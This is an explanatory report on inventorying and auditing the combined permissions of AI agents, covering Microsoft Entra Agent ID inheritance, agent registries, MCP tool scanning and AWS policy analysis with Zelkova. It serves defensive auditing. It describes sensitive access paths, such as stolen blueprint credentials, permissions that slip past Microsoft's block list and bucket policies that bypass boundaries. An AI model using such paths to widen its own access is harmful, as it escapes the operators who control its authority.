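# Seeing and auditing the combined permissions of AI agents

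## What an agent's effective authority is

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a mail search, a database query or a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). The model only produces text, some of which is structured requests to use a tool. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to decide the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the unit to analyse because that is where a plan takes effect on another system.

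Programmers write ordinary business software's calls to other systems into the code before anyone runs it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that an agent works out its sequence of calls while it runs, from its instructions and whatever it reads. It can reach the same goal through different files and services. The operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) therefore cannot tell from the program what the agent will touch, and has to ask what it could touch. That total is the agent's effective authority: everything it can bring about at a given time, directly or through other identities, tools and agents.

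### How an agent gets access

A system that protects something, such as a file store, decides each request partly by who is asking. A principal is any person, agent or service whose identity counts in that decision. Principals usually present a token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of identity or of granted access. The token carries one or more scopes, which are labels for the kinds of access it covers. These labels can be terse, such as offline_access in Microsoft's identity system, which lets an application fetch new tokens as the old ones expire, so its access outlasts the user's visit. Microsoft treats a user who grants an application any delegated permission as having granted offline_access too.

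The easiest arrangement to understand is one in which the agent has its own identity. An administrator grants permissions to that identity, and the agent requests tokens whose subject (the party the token is about) is the agent itself. Microsoft calls agents that work this way "autonomous". Some services expect an ordinary user account, for instance one with a mailbox, so Microsoft also lets an organisation create a user account that belongs only to the agent.

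An agent can also work with access delegated by a user. Delegation means that one principal gives another the right to act for it. In the flow Microsoft describes, the agent receives a token for a signed-in user and exchanges it for access to the target service, where it works with that user's permissions. Microsoft calls the user the subject of the token and the agent the actor.

The remaining route is through the stored credentials of whoever built the agent. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, the builder can attach a tool using a personal account, and the tool then works through that account for everyone who uses the agent. Microsoft warns administrators that end users may be able to retrieve information or carry out actions that only the builder's account permits. When publishing the agent, the builder sees a message, reproduced in Pentyala's (2025) walkthrough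 of the product, that anyone who receives the agent can use the original author's credentials. By default, a builder may choose either the user's credentials or the builder's own. An administrator can rule out the builder's, but every tool call then needs a live user sign-in, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. Because of these drawbacks, some organisations probably still allow builders' credentials.

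An agent's execution identity is the identity under which its actions reach the target system. This is the agent itself if it has its own account, or the user if access is delegated. If the agent uses stored credentials, its execution identity is the builder, even when someone else makes the request.

### Permission against authority

A permission is a rule in one system that allows a principal to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as a rule that lets a clerk read the folder of supplier contracts. A folder also inherits rules from the folder above it, group membership adds more rules, and a rule that denies access may cancel one that allows it. The principal's effective permissions in that system are those that remain after the system has applied all these rules.

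Under delegated access, the effective permissions are the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do on a user's behalf, according to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*. An agent with delegated permission to read all files, working for a clerk who can open two folders, can read only those two folders. When no user has signed in, there are no user permissions to narrow the application's access, so it can open any data its own permission covers. For this reason, Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* distinguishes the permissions an application has received from its effective permissions when it calls the target. Amazon Web Services' *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* uses "effective permissions" for a different intersection, between the policy that grants access to an identity and the boundary that limits it. An explicit denial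 in either one overrides any allowance.

All of this applies within one system. *Robust Composition* (2006), Miller's doctoral thesis, goes beyond it by distinguishing a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions determine what the program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

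His example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file that lists a Unix computer's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but does have permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice's code writes whatever text Bob sends into the file, then Bob has authority to write to the file. That authority depends on the two permissions, which a reviewer could look up, and on what Alice's code does, which an ordinary permission list does not record.

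In a mailing-list thread between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Karp distinguishes permission from authority using the example of a caller that has permission to invoke a service. If the service updates a database in response, the caller has authority to make that update. An agent calling tools is often in this position.

Authority also depends on how a program receives its access. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names, and because the user might name any file, it has to run with the user's full access. With `cat`, the user's shell opens the two files first and passes them to the program already open, so `cat` needs only those two files. Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full access, though `cat` doesn't need it for this job. An agent that receives a whole account in order to fetch one document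 resembles `cp`.

Zhou and Zhang define authority a little differently, as the scope of resources a principal may access and the effects it may produce. They define a permission as a unit of policy that represents one allowed operation. In their terms, a grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The word "may" suggests that authority in their sense depends on what somebody has allowed, whereas Miller's is causal, so Bob has it whether or not anyone wanted him to.

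"Effective authority" is used here in Miller's sense, because an operator also needs to count the unwanted effects. The disagreement is mostly about wording, though. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is authorised to take, and they want evaluations to cover unauthorised effects that remain possible even if the agent never produces them. They also note that permission at one boundary does not settle permission at the next, so an agent with access to a document may not have authority to send it to anyone.

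### The confused deputy

The standard example of a program misusing its authority while every permission check works as designed predates AI agents by decades. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

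The request would have failed under the user's own authority. But the compiler ran with authority from both its licence and the user who had started it, and the request didn't specify which applied to which file. This made the compiler a confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority can get to misuse its own authority.

Hardy explains that the compiler could not check for the forbidden directory's name, because that name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some requests to write there might be legitimate. His colleagues added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers the approach in the `cat` example, where the user hands over a reference that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it.

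Agents bring the problem back because they separate the same roles. The model choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct, as Surapani and colleagues observe. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for the specific action it is about to take.

### What an operator can ask

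An operator asking about an agent's reach may want to know what the agent has done, what it is permitted to do now, or what it could come to do. People confuse these questions, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Records can establish what an agent has done, provided they also show under whose authority it acted. They are weak evidence of what it could do, because a normal run can leave excessive access unused, as Zhou and Zhang note in discussing how to test agents. For example, an agent that had access to personnel files for a year but never opened them leaves much the same record as an agent without that access.

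An agent's current authority includes both its effective permissions in every system, under every execution identity, and the effects it can cause through other programs as those programs currently behave.

What it could come to do adds change over time. An administrator may widen a role, or a colleague may attach another tool. The agent may itself hold a permission to alter permissions, or be able to ask something else that does. Miller separates current permissions, which are simply the rules in force at one instant, from eventual permissions and eventual authority, which depend on what all the programs involved will do. He puts the quantities in order of size:

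current permissions ⊆ eventual permissions ⊆ eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The topology-based bound counts every path that the current arrangement of permissions leaves open, assuming that any program along a path might do anything it can. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it takes into account how some of the programs are known to behave. For example, a filter might be known never to forward a certain kind of request.

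Miller rates eventual authority itself as intractable to calculate but both bounds as safe, meaning that any effect missing from a bound is also missing from the eventual authority. An operator can therefore rule out effects outside a bound, but effects inside it may or may not be possible, and a loose bound leaves many of them uncertain. Checking current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because the absence of a rule for Bob doesn't establish what Alice might do at Bob's request. Miller's analysis covers only overt causes, which run through the system's own rules, and excludes covert channels. His definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, 2016) later proposed formal versions in a small object-oriented calculus.

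An ordinary permission list is of limited help with these questions. The connection settings page in Copilot Studio is a typical example. According to Microsoft, its table shows each connection's name, the tools and knowledge sources that use it, and its status, such as connected or expired. Another view adds a description, creation details and sign-in settings. An operator can learn from this that the agent has a working connection to a file store, but Microsoft's description does not mention the folders that the connected account can open. The operator has to check those in the file store, where an agent that uses its builder's account may not appear under its own name.

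A single system's permission list can also be incomplete, even for that system. According to Microsoft, an application may get access to data in Microsoft's cloud through permissions on Microsoft Graph, the common interface to that data, or through separate systems of roles, and some requests need both. So a permission list covers part of what the agent is allowed to do now. It contains nothing about what the agent has done, and almost nothing about what it could come to do.

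Microsoft has said as much about the combined picture. In guidance of 16 July 2026, Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each integration may look low-risk when a reviewer takes it alone, but together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Combined access, the company writes, "may result in broader effective permissions than evaluated individually". (It uses "effective permissions" for a total across systems, which is closer to effective authority.)

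The same guidance says that teams consistently fail to answer whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated scope or a mix of the two, and it urges organisations to analyse permissions in aggregate as well as role by role. The guidance comes from a company that sells identity products, and it describes a typical scenario without saying how often it occurs. The reasoning doesn't depend on that frequency, though, and is the same as Miller's argument, with an email account and a ticketing system in place of Alice and Bob.

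### The invoice assistant

Mara, a fictional employee in a company's finance department, has built an invoice assistant, an agent that helps colleagues find out what has happened to a supplier's bill. It reads a shared mailbox where suppliers send their invoices, and anyone outside the company can email that mailbox. It also reads files through Mara's own account, which she connected when she built the assistant. Because of her job, that account can also open payroll. The assistant creates tickets when an invoice needs attention, and it can call a second agent, the reporting agent, which publishes web pages. Forty employees are allowed to use the assistant.

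An administrator who opens each system in turn finds the following.

| Where the administrator looks | What appears there |
|---|---|
| Mail system, access to the invoice mailbox | Invoice assistant: read messages |
| Mail system, delivery settings | Invoice mailbox: accepts mail from outside senders |
| File store | Mara: read the invoice folder, read the payroll folder |
| Ticket system | Invoice assistant: create tickets |
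| Agent-building platform, connections | Invoice assistant: file store, connected, author's credentials |
| Agent-building platform, sharing | Invoice assistant: forty employees may use it |
| Reporting agent, permitted callers | Invoice assistant |
| Web publishing system | Reporting agent: create and publish pages |

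## Finding every identity, credential and tool an agent uses

The administrator who filled in the table for the invoice assistant already knew which systems to open. Often nobody has a list of those systems, so someone has to build an inventory, a record of each agent, the identities it acts under, the credentials that let it use those identities, and the tools it can call. Any calculation of effective authority starts from this inventory and cannot correct it. For example, Miller's bounds rule out an effect only if the collector (the program or person gathering the records) has found every permission that could lead to it. If the inventory lacks Mara's connection to the file store, the calculation will understate the assistant's authority, and the result won't show that payroll is missing.

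Collecting this information also requires a lot of access. Rencore, which sells software for governing workplace systems, lists the permissions its collector needs: one to read Microsoft's identity directory, one for the Azure cloud, eight for Dataverse (Microsoft's business database) and fourteen for ChatGPT. A collector with all of these can read a great deal about the organisation, so the inventory should include the collector too.

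### Agent registries

An agent registry is a catalogue of agents, and often of their tools as well. Agents reach many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for finding and calling tools offered by separate programs, known as MCP servers. A registry entry may contain few details. For an agent without an identity in Microsoft's directory, Microsoft lists the name, a registry number, the platform, the skills and a logo. An administrator can't tell from these which files the agent can open.

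Microsoft keeps its main agent registry in Agent 365, its product for managing agents. It describes the registry as an inventory of all the agents in an organisation, including those from other companies. According to Microsoft's guidance, the administration site for Microsoft Entra, its identity directory, covers only agents that have an Entra identity. Semperis, which sells identity-security software, registered one agent with an Entra identity and one without. Both appeared in the registry, but registering the second did not create an identity for it. Microsoft acknowledges that the registry, in turn, may not list some older blueprints, the templates from which Entra creates agent identities, until someone registers them.

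Changes to the registry's software can also leave agents unlisted. According to Topedia's *Retirement of the agentRegistry API and new licensing requirements*, Microsoft began retiring an older registration interface on 15 June 2026. This affected organisations whose custom agents register themselves through it. A deployment script that still calls the old interface may fail to register new agents, even though the agents work.

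AWS opened a preview of its Agent Registry in April 2026 and made it generally available on 31 August. The registry catalogues agents, tools, MCP servers and skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) reports that the agents can run on AWS, on another cloud or on the company's own machines. In the preview, teams created records by hand or from a web address. A curator approves or rejects pending records and retires unused ones, according to AWS's documentation. A registry that relies on people to create records will not include an agent whose builder never created one, so it cannot guarantee the "complete visibility into their AI landscape" that AWS promises teams.

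Google automatically adds an agent to its registry when a team deploys it on Google's Agent Runtime, according to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*. If the agent doesn't implement Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard by which agents declare their capabilities and identity, Google still creates an entry but cannot automatically capture the agent's web address, identity or A2A skills. Without the identity, a collector cannot connect the agent's name to any permission. Teams have to register an agent by hand if it runs outside Google's supported services, according to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration*.

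Google's registry also generates the identifiers that Google Cloud's security policies use to refer to agents and tools. Administrators need an agent's identifier to write a policy about it, which probably gives teams a stronger reason to register agents than a catalogue alone would. For a collector, an entry created automatically at deployment is better evidence than one that somebody has to fill in by hand. But automatic registration covers only the provider's own runtime, so a company that uses several clouds has to reconcile several registries. Microsoft has a preview feature, registry sync, that brings agents from other clouds into its registry.

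Microsoft's *Require Users to Register Agents in Agent 365 Registry Before Use* warns that unregistered agents may lack a clear owner or run under ambiguous or duplicated identities. A registration rule helps most when an agent cannot get credentials without registering. Otherwise, the inventory misses the agents of people who ignore the rule.

### How Microsoft Entra represents an agent

Entra keeps a separate directory, called a tenant, for each organisation. Within a tenant, Entra Agent ID uses several objects to represent one agent. The agent identity blueprint is a template that holds the credentials and settings that agents of one type share. The blueprint principal represents that blueprint in a particular tenant. The agent identity is the account an individual agent uses, sometimes alongside a user account. If Mara's company ran separate copies of the invoice assistant for two offices,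 it might have one blueprint, one blueprint principal and two agent identities.

To sign in an agent identity, the blueprint uses its own credential to get an exchange token for that identity. The agent identity then trades this token for an access token to the target service. In tests published in June 2026, the security-testing company Compass Security could add credentials only to the blueprint. Semperis also found that Microsoft's interface rejects credentials added to an agent identity, although the identity's data format has fields for them. A collector that checks only those fields will wrongly report that the agent has no credential. It has to check the blueprint. A stolen blueprint credential could expose every agent identity created from that blueprint.

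The permissions are also in several places. Microsoft distinguishes the following settings and grants:

| Setting or grant | Who controls it | Does it give access? |
|---|---|---|
| Required resource access, a list on the blueprint | Developer | No. It declares what the agent needs, for administrators to review |
| Inheritable permissions, also on the blueprint | Developer | No. It names the services whose permissions may pass to agent identities |
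| Consent on the blueprint principal | Tenant administrator | Yes, and every agent identity from the blueprint inherits it if the service is inheritable |
| Consent on an agent identity | Tenant administrator | Yes, for that identity only |

Entra combines the grants when it issues a token:

permissions in the token = D ∪ (G ∩ H)

Here D is the set of permissions granted directly to the agent identity, G is the set granted to the blueprint principal, and H is the set that the blueprint allows agent identities to inherit. ∩ means the permissions in both sets, and ∪ means those in either. Suppose D is empty, but an administrator has granted the blueprint principal User.Read.All, which covers every user's profile, and the blueprint allows agent identities to inherit Microsoft Graph permissions. The agent can then read every profile, although a reviewer who opens the agent identity may find no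 permissions there.

Semperis found that the beta version of Microsoft Graph now has two fields for the permissions an agent identity inherits, but the stable version, v1.0, has none. Tools that use v1.0, as many presumably do, therefore also have to read the blueprint and its principal and calculate the inherited permissions. Microsoft's documentation warns that these permissions appear only in the token, and not on the agent identity in the administration site or through Graph. That warning seems out of date for the beta but still applies to v1.0. Microsoft also provides a command that checks whether agent identities will inherit a blueprint's permissions.

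The list of required resource access can't reliably replace this calculation, because an administrator can consent to a permission that is missing from the list if the request names it explicitly. If the service is inheritable, every agent identity from the blueprint then receives that permission. Under the allAllowed setting, described in Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, agent identities also receive whatever an administrator later grants the blueprint principal, so an agent's access can grow without any change to its own directory entry.

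A count of an agent's permissions can mislead if it omits inherited access. Rencore records the number of delegated permission grants "on the identity" for each agent. If this includes only direct grants, as the description suggests, the count would be zero for an agent that inherits all its access.

### What Microsoft blocks, and what it leaves open

Microsoft blocks agents from receiving some permissions and roles. The blocked Graph permissions include those that give control over all applications, all user accounts or all role assignments. A preview version of the full list has nearly sixty entries, including broad permissions to read files, sites and chats. Someone compiling an inventory could in principle use this list to rule out certain kinds of access without checking each agent.

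Compass Security's results suggest caution about relying on Entra's block list to limit an agent's permissions. The company tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six Graph permissions that Compass classes as dangerous. One of these, Application.ReadUpdate.All, lets an agent add credentials to existing applications, although Microsoft blocks the similar Application.ReadWrite.All. The proportion blocked, about 9%, is not very informative, since most of the 1,041 permissions may be harmless. The six dangerous permissions matter more, because an administrator who trusted the block list would probably assume that agents couldn't have them. Compass did the work in about two weeks and notes that the product is changing quickly, so some details may already differ.

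Directory roles raise the same difficulty. Agents cannot become Global Administrators, and Microsoft's authorization guidance says they can receive only lower-privileged roles, such as a reader role. But the guidance's list of allowed roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which Semperis regards as among the most sensitive in practice. The guidance also once barred custom roles, which organisations define themselves, but Microsoft has since removed that restriction, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. A collector should therefore read the roles an agent actually has rather than infer them from the documentation.

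None of these lists is complete, because Exchange and Teams have their own ways of granting access to agents, and custom applications can define their own roles. An access package can give an agent a set of permissions for a limited period, so the inventory should also record when they expire.

A collector also has to record who controls each object. Compass ran roughly 460 tests to see which roles, owners and permissions could change an agent's objects, and about 60 of the attempted changes succeeded. Blueprint owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could make every change that Compass tried on a blueprint, including adding a credential. Sponsors, the people Entra lists as responsible for an agent, could only add other sponsors. An inventory that records only a "responsible person" may therefore omit the people who can act as the agent.

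Compass has added these checks to EntraFalcon, its free collection tool. The tool reads blueprints, blueprint principals, agent identities and agents' user accounts, then reports their direct and inherited permissions, group memberships, directory roles and Azure roles, with a risk score for each object. Its coverage of one vendor's directory is close to complete, but data on an agent's access to outside systems, such as a ticketing system, would have to come from another source.

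A blueprint can also belong to another company. The customer's tenant then contains the blueprint principal and the agent identities, but the credentials stay in the supplier's tenant, where the customer's collector can't read them. Compass found that the token for a blueprint principal always includes permission to create agent identities, even when neither the administration site nor Graph lists that permission as granted. The supplier can therefore add agent identities to the customer's tenant, which would make an earlier inventory incomplete.

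Some agents don't appear in Entra as agents. Older Copilot Studio agents appear as standard applications, and Semperis separates them from newer ones by checking for a blueprint number. Agents from Agent Builder, a simpler Microsoft product, have neither an application registration nor an agent identity, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. EntraDiff records that Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID automatically in September 2026. That should leave fewer agents listed as standard applications, but during the move a collector still has to search both application and agent entries, and perhaps match an agent's old identity to its new one.

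### Consents, cloud roles and connections

Many agents get access through OAuth, a standard that lets someone authorise an application to use a service without giving it their password. The service keeps a consent record listing the application, its scopes, and the user who agreed or the organisation the consent covers. The record does not list the files or messages the user can open. Each service keeps its own records, so a company that checks only its Microsoft consents will miss an employee's agreement to connect an agent to an outside document service. Employees can also bring an outside company's agent into Entra through the consent page Microsoft shows when they first sign in to the agent.

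Cloud role assignments are another source. In Azure, administrators assign roles on a particular resource or a group of resources. Each assignment records the identity, the role and where it applies, but not what the role allows, so the collector also needs the role's definition. Compass encountered no restrictions on which Azure roles it could assign to agent identities, including Owner, which gives full control of a resource. A collector that read only directory roles would miss an Owner assignment.

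Workflow connections, such as those in Copilot Studio, link an agent to the account that a tool uses. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that administrators can now review the permissions of an agent's connectors in Entra. This review may not show what a connection can access when it uses a person's own account, as the invoice assistant's does. To determine that, the collector needs a connection record that includes the account as well as the status.

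Similarly, the inventory should list a shared service account under every agent that uses it. An organisation creates this kind of account for software and uses it for several programs at once. If five agents use the same account, the directory contains one principal, and each agent has all of that principal's permissions. When the target system later records that the account deleted a file, the account name alone won't identify the agent responsible.

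### Tools and secrets on a developer's machine

A developer can install an agent on a laptop and add tools without using a registry. The agent's configuration file then lists its MCP servers. Snyk Agent Scan, a tool from the security company Snyk, looks for these files where thirteen known agents, such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, normally keep them. It also looks for skills. A user can direct it to a file elsewhere, but it can easily miss an unfamiliar agent in an unusual folder.

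The configuration file for an MCP server that runs on the same machine usually gives the command that starts the server, but it may not list the server's tools. The scanner therefore runs the command, connects to the server and requests its tool descriptions. This is risky because a malicious configuration file can contain a harmful command, which the scan will execute. Snyk warns users about this and recommends scanning files they don't trust in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

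Before starting each local server in an interactive scan, Snyk's tool shows the user the command and the names of the server's environment variables, but hides their values. (Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords or access keys.) If the user declines, the scanner records the refusal and doesn't start the server. Declining makes the scan safer but the list of tools less complete. Automated scans have no user to ask, so the operator has to choose an option that starts every server without a prompt. By default, the scanner also stops waiting for a server after ten seconds, so a slow server may be missing from the results.

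The name of an environment variable can show that the agent has a key to some service, but not which account the key belongs to or what it permits. A collector can find this out by matching the key to a record at the service that issued it, preferably by key ID or fingerprint so that the secret stays out of the inventory. It should also look beyond the variables in the configuration file, because a program with shell access may be able to read other credentials that the developer has stored on the machine, including ones for services that no configured tool uses.

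Snyk's scanner then checks what it has found for malicious instructions and risky combinations of tools. To do this, it sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, but not the contents or results of tool calls. An organisation that considers its tool descriptions confidential may prefer the option that only prints them.

The list can be out of date by the next day. A remote server's operator can add a tool without touching the developer's machine, and a command that always fetches the newest version of a package may start different software tomorrow. Snyk offers a background mode that scans machines at regular intervals and reports to a central service. This shortens the time a new tool goes unnoticed but doesn't eliminate the delay. An organisation could store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and require a new review whenever the fingerprint changes. This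 would not detect a change in what the tool does if its name, description and inputs stayed the same.

### Checking whether the inventory is complete

To check its inventory for gaps, a collector can compare sources that different people or systems maintain and investigate anything that appears in only one of them. Counting the entries cannot show that the inventory is complete, because nobody knows the true total.

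| Compare | With | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entries | Blueprints, agent identities and application entries in directories | An unregistered agent, or one that signs in another way |
| Permissions calculated from the directory | Permissions in a newly issued token | The calculation missed an inherited grant, or someone changed one |
| Connections on agent-building platforms | Accounts in the connected services | An agent uses a personal or shared account |
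| Identities and keys in the inventory | Sign-in and key-use records | An agent or credential that nobody has listed |
| Tools from the last scan | Tools the servers offer now | Someone has added, removed or altered a tool |
| Machines scanned | Machines the organisation manages | The scan missed a developer's machine |

The comparison should use permanent identifiers where they exist, because two teams can give different agents the same name. The inventory should also record when data was collected from each source and any errors that occurred. Otherwise, an empty result from a server that failed to start looks the same as one from a server with no tools.

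An agent creates sign-in records by working, so these records can reveal agents that nobody registered. Microsoft provides them alongside the granted permissions for each agent identity. An idle agent leaves no recent record but may still have all its access. EntraDiff describes a preview policy from Microsoft that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity and disables the identity after 90, but an administrator has to switch it on. A collector that removed every identity without a sign-in in the past month would miss agents that could still act.

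Comparing the registry with the directory might not reveal a problem with the invoice assistant, since it could have a correct entry in both. Checking the assistant's connections against the accounts behind them finds its access to payroll. An agent that an employee runs on a home computer with a personal key is harder to find, because it may be absent from the registry, the directory and the machine scan. The service that accepts the key may record its use, but under the employee's name.

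## Working out what one system's policies allow

An inventory lists permissions as administrators wrote them. Working out the effective permissions requires applying the system's own rules for combining policies, which can be complicated even when every policy is in one place. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a good example because it publishes its decision logic and its researchers have built tools that analyze that logic mathematically.

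On AWS, an agent can run under a role, an identity that a program takes on for a limited time. Each use of the role is a session with its own temporary credentials. The policy attached to the role is one of several that affect what the session can do. The owner of a file store can attach another to the store, the organisation can set limits for all its accounts, and whoever starts the session can narrow its permissions further.

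### One request, step by step

Suppose the reporting agent from the invoice example runs on AWS under a role. It tries to read `reports/payroll/summary.csv` from a bucket, a container for files in AWS's storage service, S3. The bucket and the role belong to the same AWS account. AWS refuses requests by default, so some policy has to allow this one. AWS (2025) describes the checks in this order:

| Check | Who or what the policy applies to | Contents in this example | Result |
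|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit denial | Any applicable policy | Nothing forbids the request | Continue |
| Resource control policy | Resources in the organisation's accounts | Allows everything | Continue |
| Service control policy | Identities in the organisation's accounts | Allows reading from storage | Continue |
| Resource-based policy | The bucket | Does not mention the role | Continue, but the role's own policy must now allow the request |
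| Identity-based policy | The role | Allows reading `reports/*` | Continue |
| Permissions boundary | The role, as a limit | Allows reading `*/summary.csv` | Continue |
| Session policy | This session only | Allows reading `reports/invoices/*` | Refuse |

The asterisk matches any run of characters. The refusal in the last row is an implicit denial, because no policy forbids the request but one that had to allow it does not. If the agent starts its next session without a session policy, AWS supplies a default one and the same request succeeds. An administrator who reads only the role's identity-based policy would therefore expect the request to succeed in both sessions, though it fails in the first.

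For a role session within one account, and for most kinds of resource, the logic comes down to this:

allowed = ¬D ∧ O ∧ [ N ∨ ( (I ∨ R) ∧ B ∧ S ) ]

The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Each letter is either true or false:

- D: some applicable policy explicitly denies the request.
- O: the organisation's resource control and service control policies both allow it.
- I: the identity-based policy allows it.
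- R: the resource-based policy allows it for the role.
- N: the resource-based policy allows it for this session by name.
- B and S: the permissions boundary and the session policy allow it.

If the organisation's policies, the boundary or the session policy don't exist, they count as allowing the request.

If the bucket's policy names the session itself, AWS allows the request even when the boundary and session policy do not. The same happens if the bucket's policy admits everyone on condition that they are using a particular role. The agent can therefore have access that its boundary was meant to prevent, and only the bucket's owner would know. An explicit denial or the organisation's limits would still block the request.

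AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives simpler rules for pairs of policies. An identity-based policy and a resource-based policy together grant everything that either one allows, while a policy paired with a boundary grants only what both allow. These rules work in the ordinary case but do not cover N. Other exceptions are encryption keys and roles, whose own policies must explicitly allow access, and requests from one account to another, which need permission from both accounts.

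### Simulating a request

An administrator can test a request like this in AWS's policy simulator, which applies the policies without contacting the storage service. The administrator chooses the role, the action and the file, and supplies values for conditions such as the network address. The simulator returns "allowed" or "denied" and usually identifies the policy responsible. It can also test a draft policy before anyone attaches it.

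AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* warns that the simulator's results can differ from those of the live system. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is AWS's permission system. The simulator doesn't support resource control policies or use real values from production. Its results may also be wrong when a program uses one role to take on another, as agents that hand work to each other might well do. According to AWS, it also doesn't simulate resource-based policies for roles, so it could miss a bucket policy that gives the reporting agent access.

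Even a perfect simulator would check only the requests someone thought to try. To confirm that the agent cannot read any payroll file, the administrator would have to test every possible file name under every combination of conditions. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) report in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that some AWS users tried to list all possible requests and soon found it intractable. Others searched policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a user's name. This is quick, but it can miss dangerous policies because it ignores how a policy's statements interact.

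### Turning a policy into a formula

Backes and colleagues describe Zelkova, an AWS tool that can cover all possible requests at once. It uses symbolic analysis, in which the details of the request are unknowns, much like *x* in algebra. The main ones are the principal *p*, the action *a* and the resource *r*. Zelkova converts each policy statement into a condition on them, and the whole policy becomes:

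(some "allow" statement matches) ∧ ¬(some "deny" statement matches)

Zelkova then passes the formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The "theories" are built-in rules for things like text, whole numbers and network addresses. Any values the solver finds describe a request that the policy allows. If the solver proves that the conditions contradict one another, no such request exists.

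The reporting agent's policies make a small example. Its role may read names that begin with `reports/`, and its boundary allows only names that end in `/summary.csv`. Both look narrow and neither mentions payroll. When there is no session policy and the bucket's policy grants nothing, a request has to satisfy both. The administrator wants to know whether any such request could reach a payroll folder, and gives the solver this formula:

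*a* = read ∧ *r* begins with "reports/" ∧ *r* ends with "/summary.csv" ∧ *r* contains "/payroll/"

The solver can return *r* = "reports/payroll/summary.csv". The file doesn't have to exist yet, because the formula covers possible names rather than the bucket's current contents. If the administrator adds an explicit denial for `*/payroll/*`, the formula requires *r* both to contain "/payroll/" and not to contain it. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which is a proof for every possible name. The proof covers only names, so if somebody saves the same salaries as `reports/staff/summary.csv`, the agent can read them.

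The same method can compare two policies. In an example from Backes and colleagues, policy X lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. To check that Y allows at least as much as X, the solver looks for a request that X allows and Y denies (X ∧ ¬Y), and finds none. It can find many requests that Y allows and X denies, such as a stranger reading the class list. Because Y blocks only students from the answers, the public can read those too.

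Because of this, an administrator can also write a security requirement as a policy. For example, the rule that files may be read only from the university's network becomes a policy that allows reading files from that network and all unrelated actions. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything the requirement policy doesn't.

Small details of a policy language can change who has access. One policy in the paper lets anybody send messages, although it appears to accept them only from a named source. It uses an operator that checks the source only if the request includes one, so a request without a source passes. A reviewer could easily miss this, but Zelkova's check for public access catches it.

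Zelkova also has to translate wildcards carefully. The pattern `ab*bc` matches any text that begins with ab and ends with bc, except "abc", so Zelkova has to exclude that case. Patterns with more wildcards need more powerful methods, and the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or encounters something it cannot translate, and an auditor should treat that result as an open question rather than a pass.

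The 2018 version reported only the result of a check. Its authors planned to also report the request the solver found, which would help an administrator understand what to fix.

### Analysing several policies together

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and combining its answers afterwards can give the wrong result. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) show why in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, using a role called Ace in account 111 and a bucket called Photo in account 222. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, and Ace's policy lets it read the bucket. AWS allows the request because account 222 has granted access to account 111, which has delegated that access to Ace. But an analysis of the bucket's policy alone finds no mention of Ace and concludes that the policy does not allow Ace access. An auditor who requires both policies to allow Ace would therefore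 miss a real access path.

Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, solves this by checking the bucket's policy twice, first with Ace as the principal and then with the account. Leaving explicit denials aside, the request succeeds if Ace's own policy allows it and the bucket's policy allows it in at least one of the two checks. The tool combines all the policies involved into a single formula this way, using Zelkova for each one.

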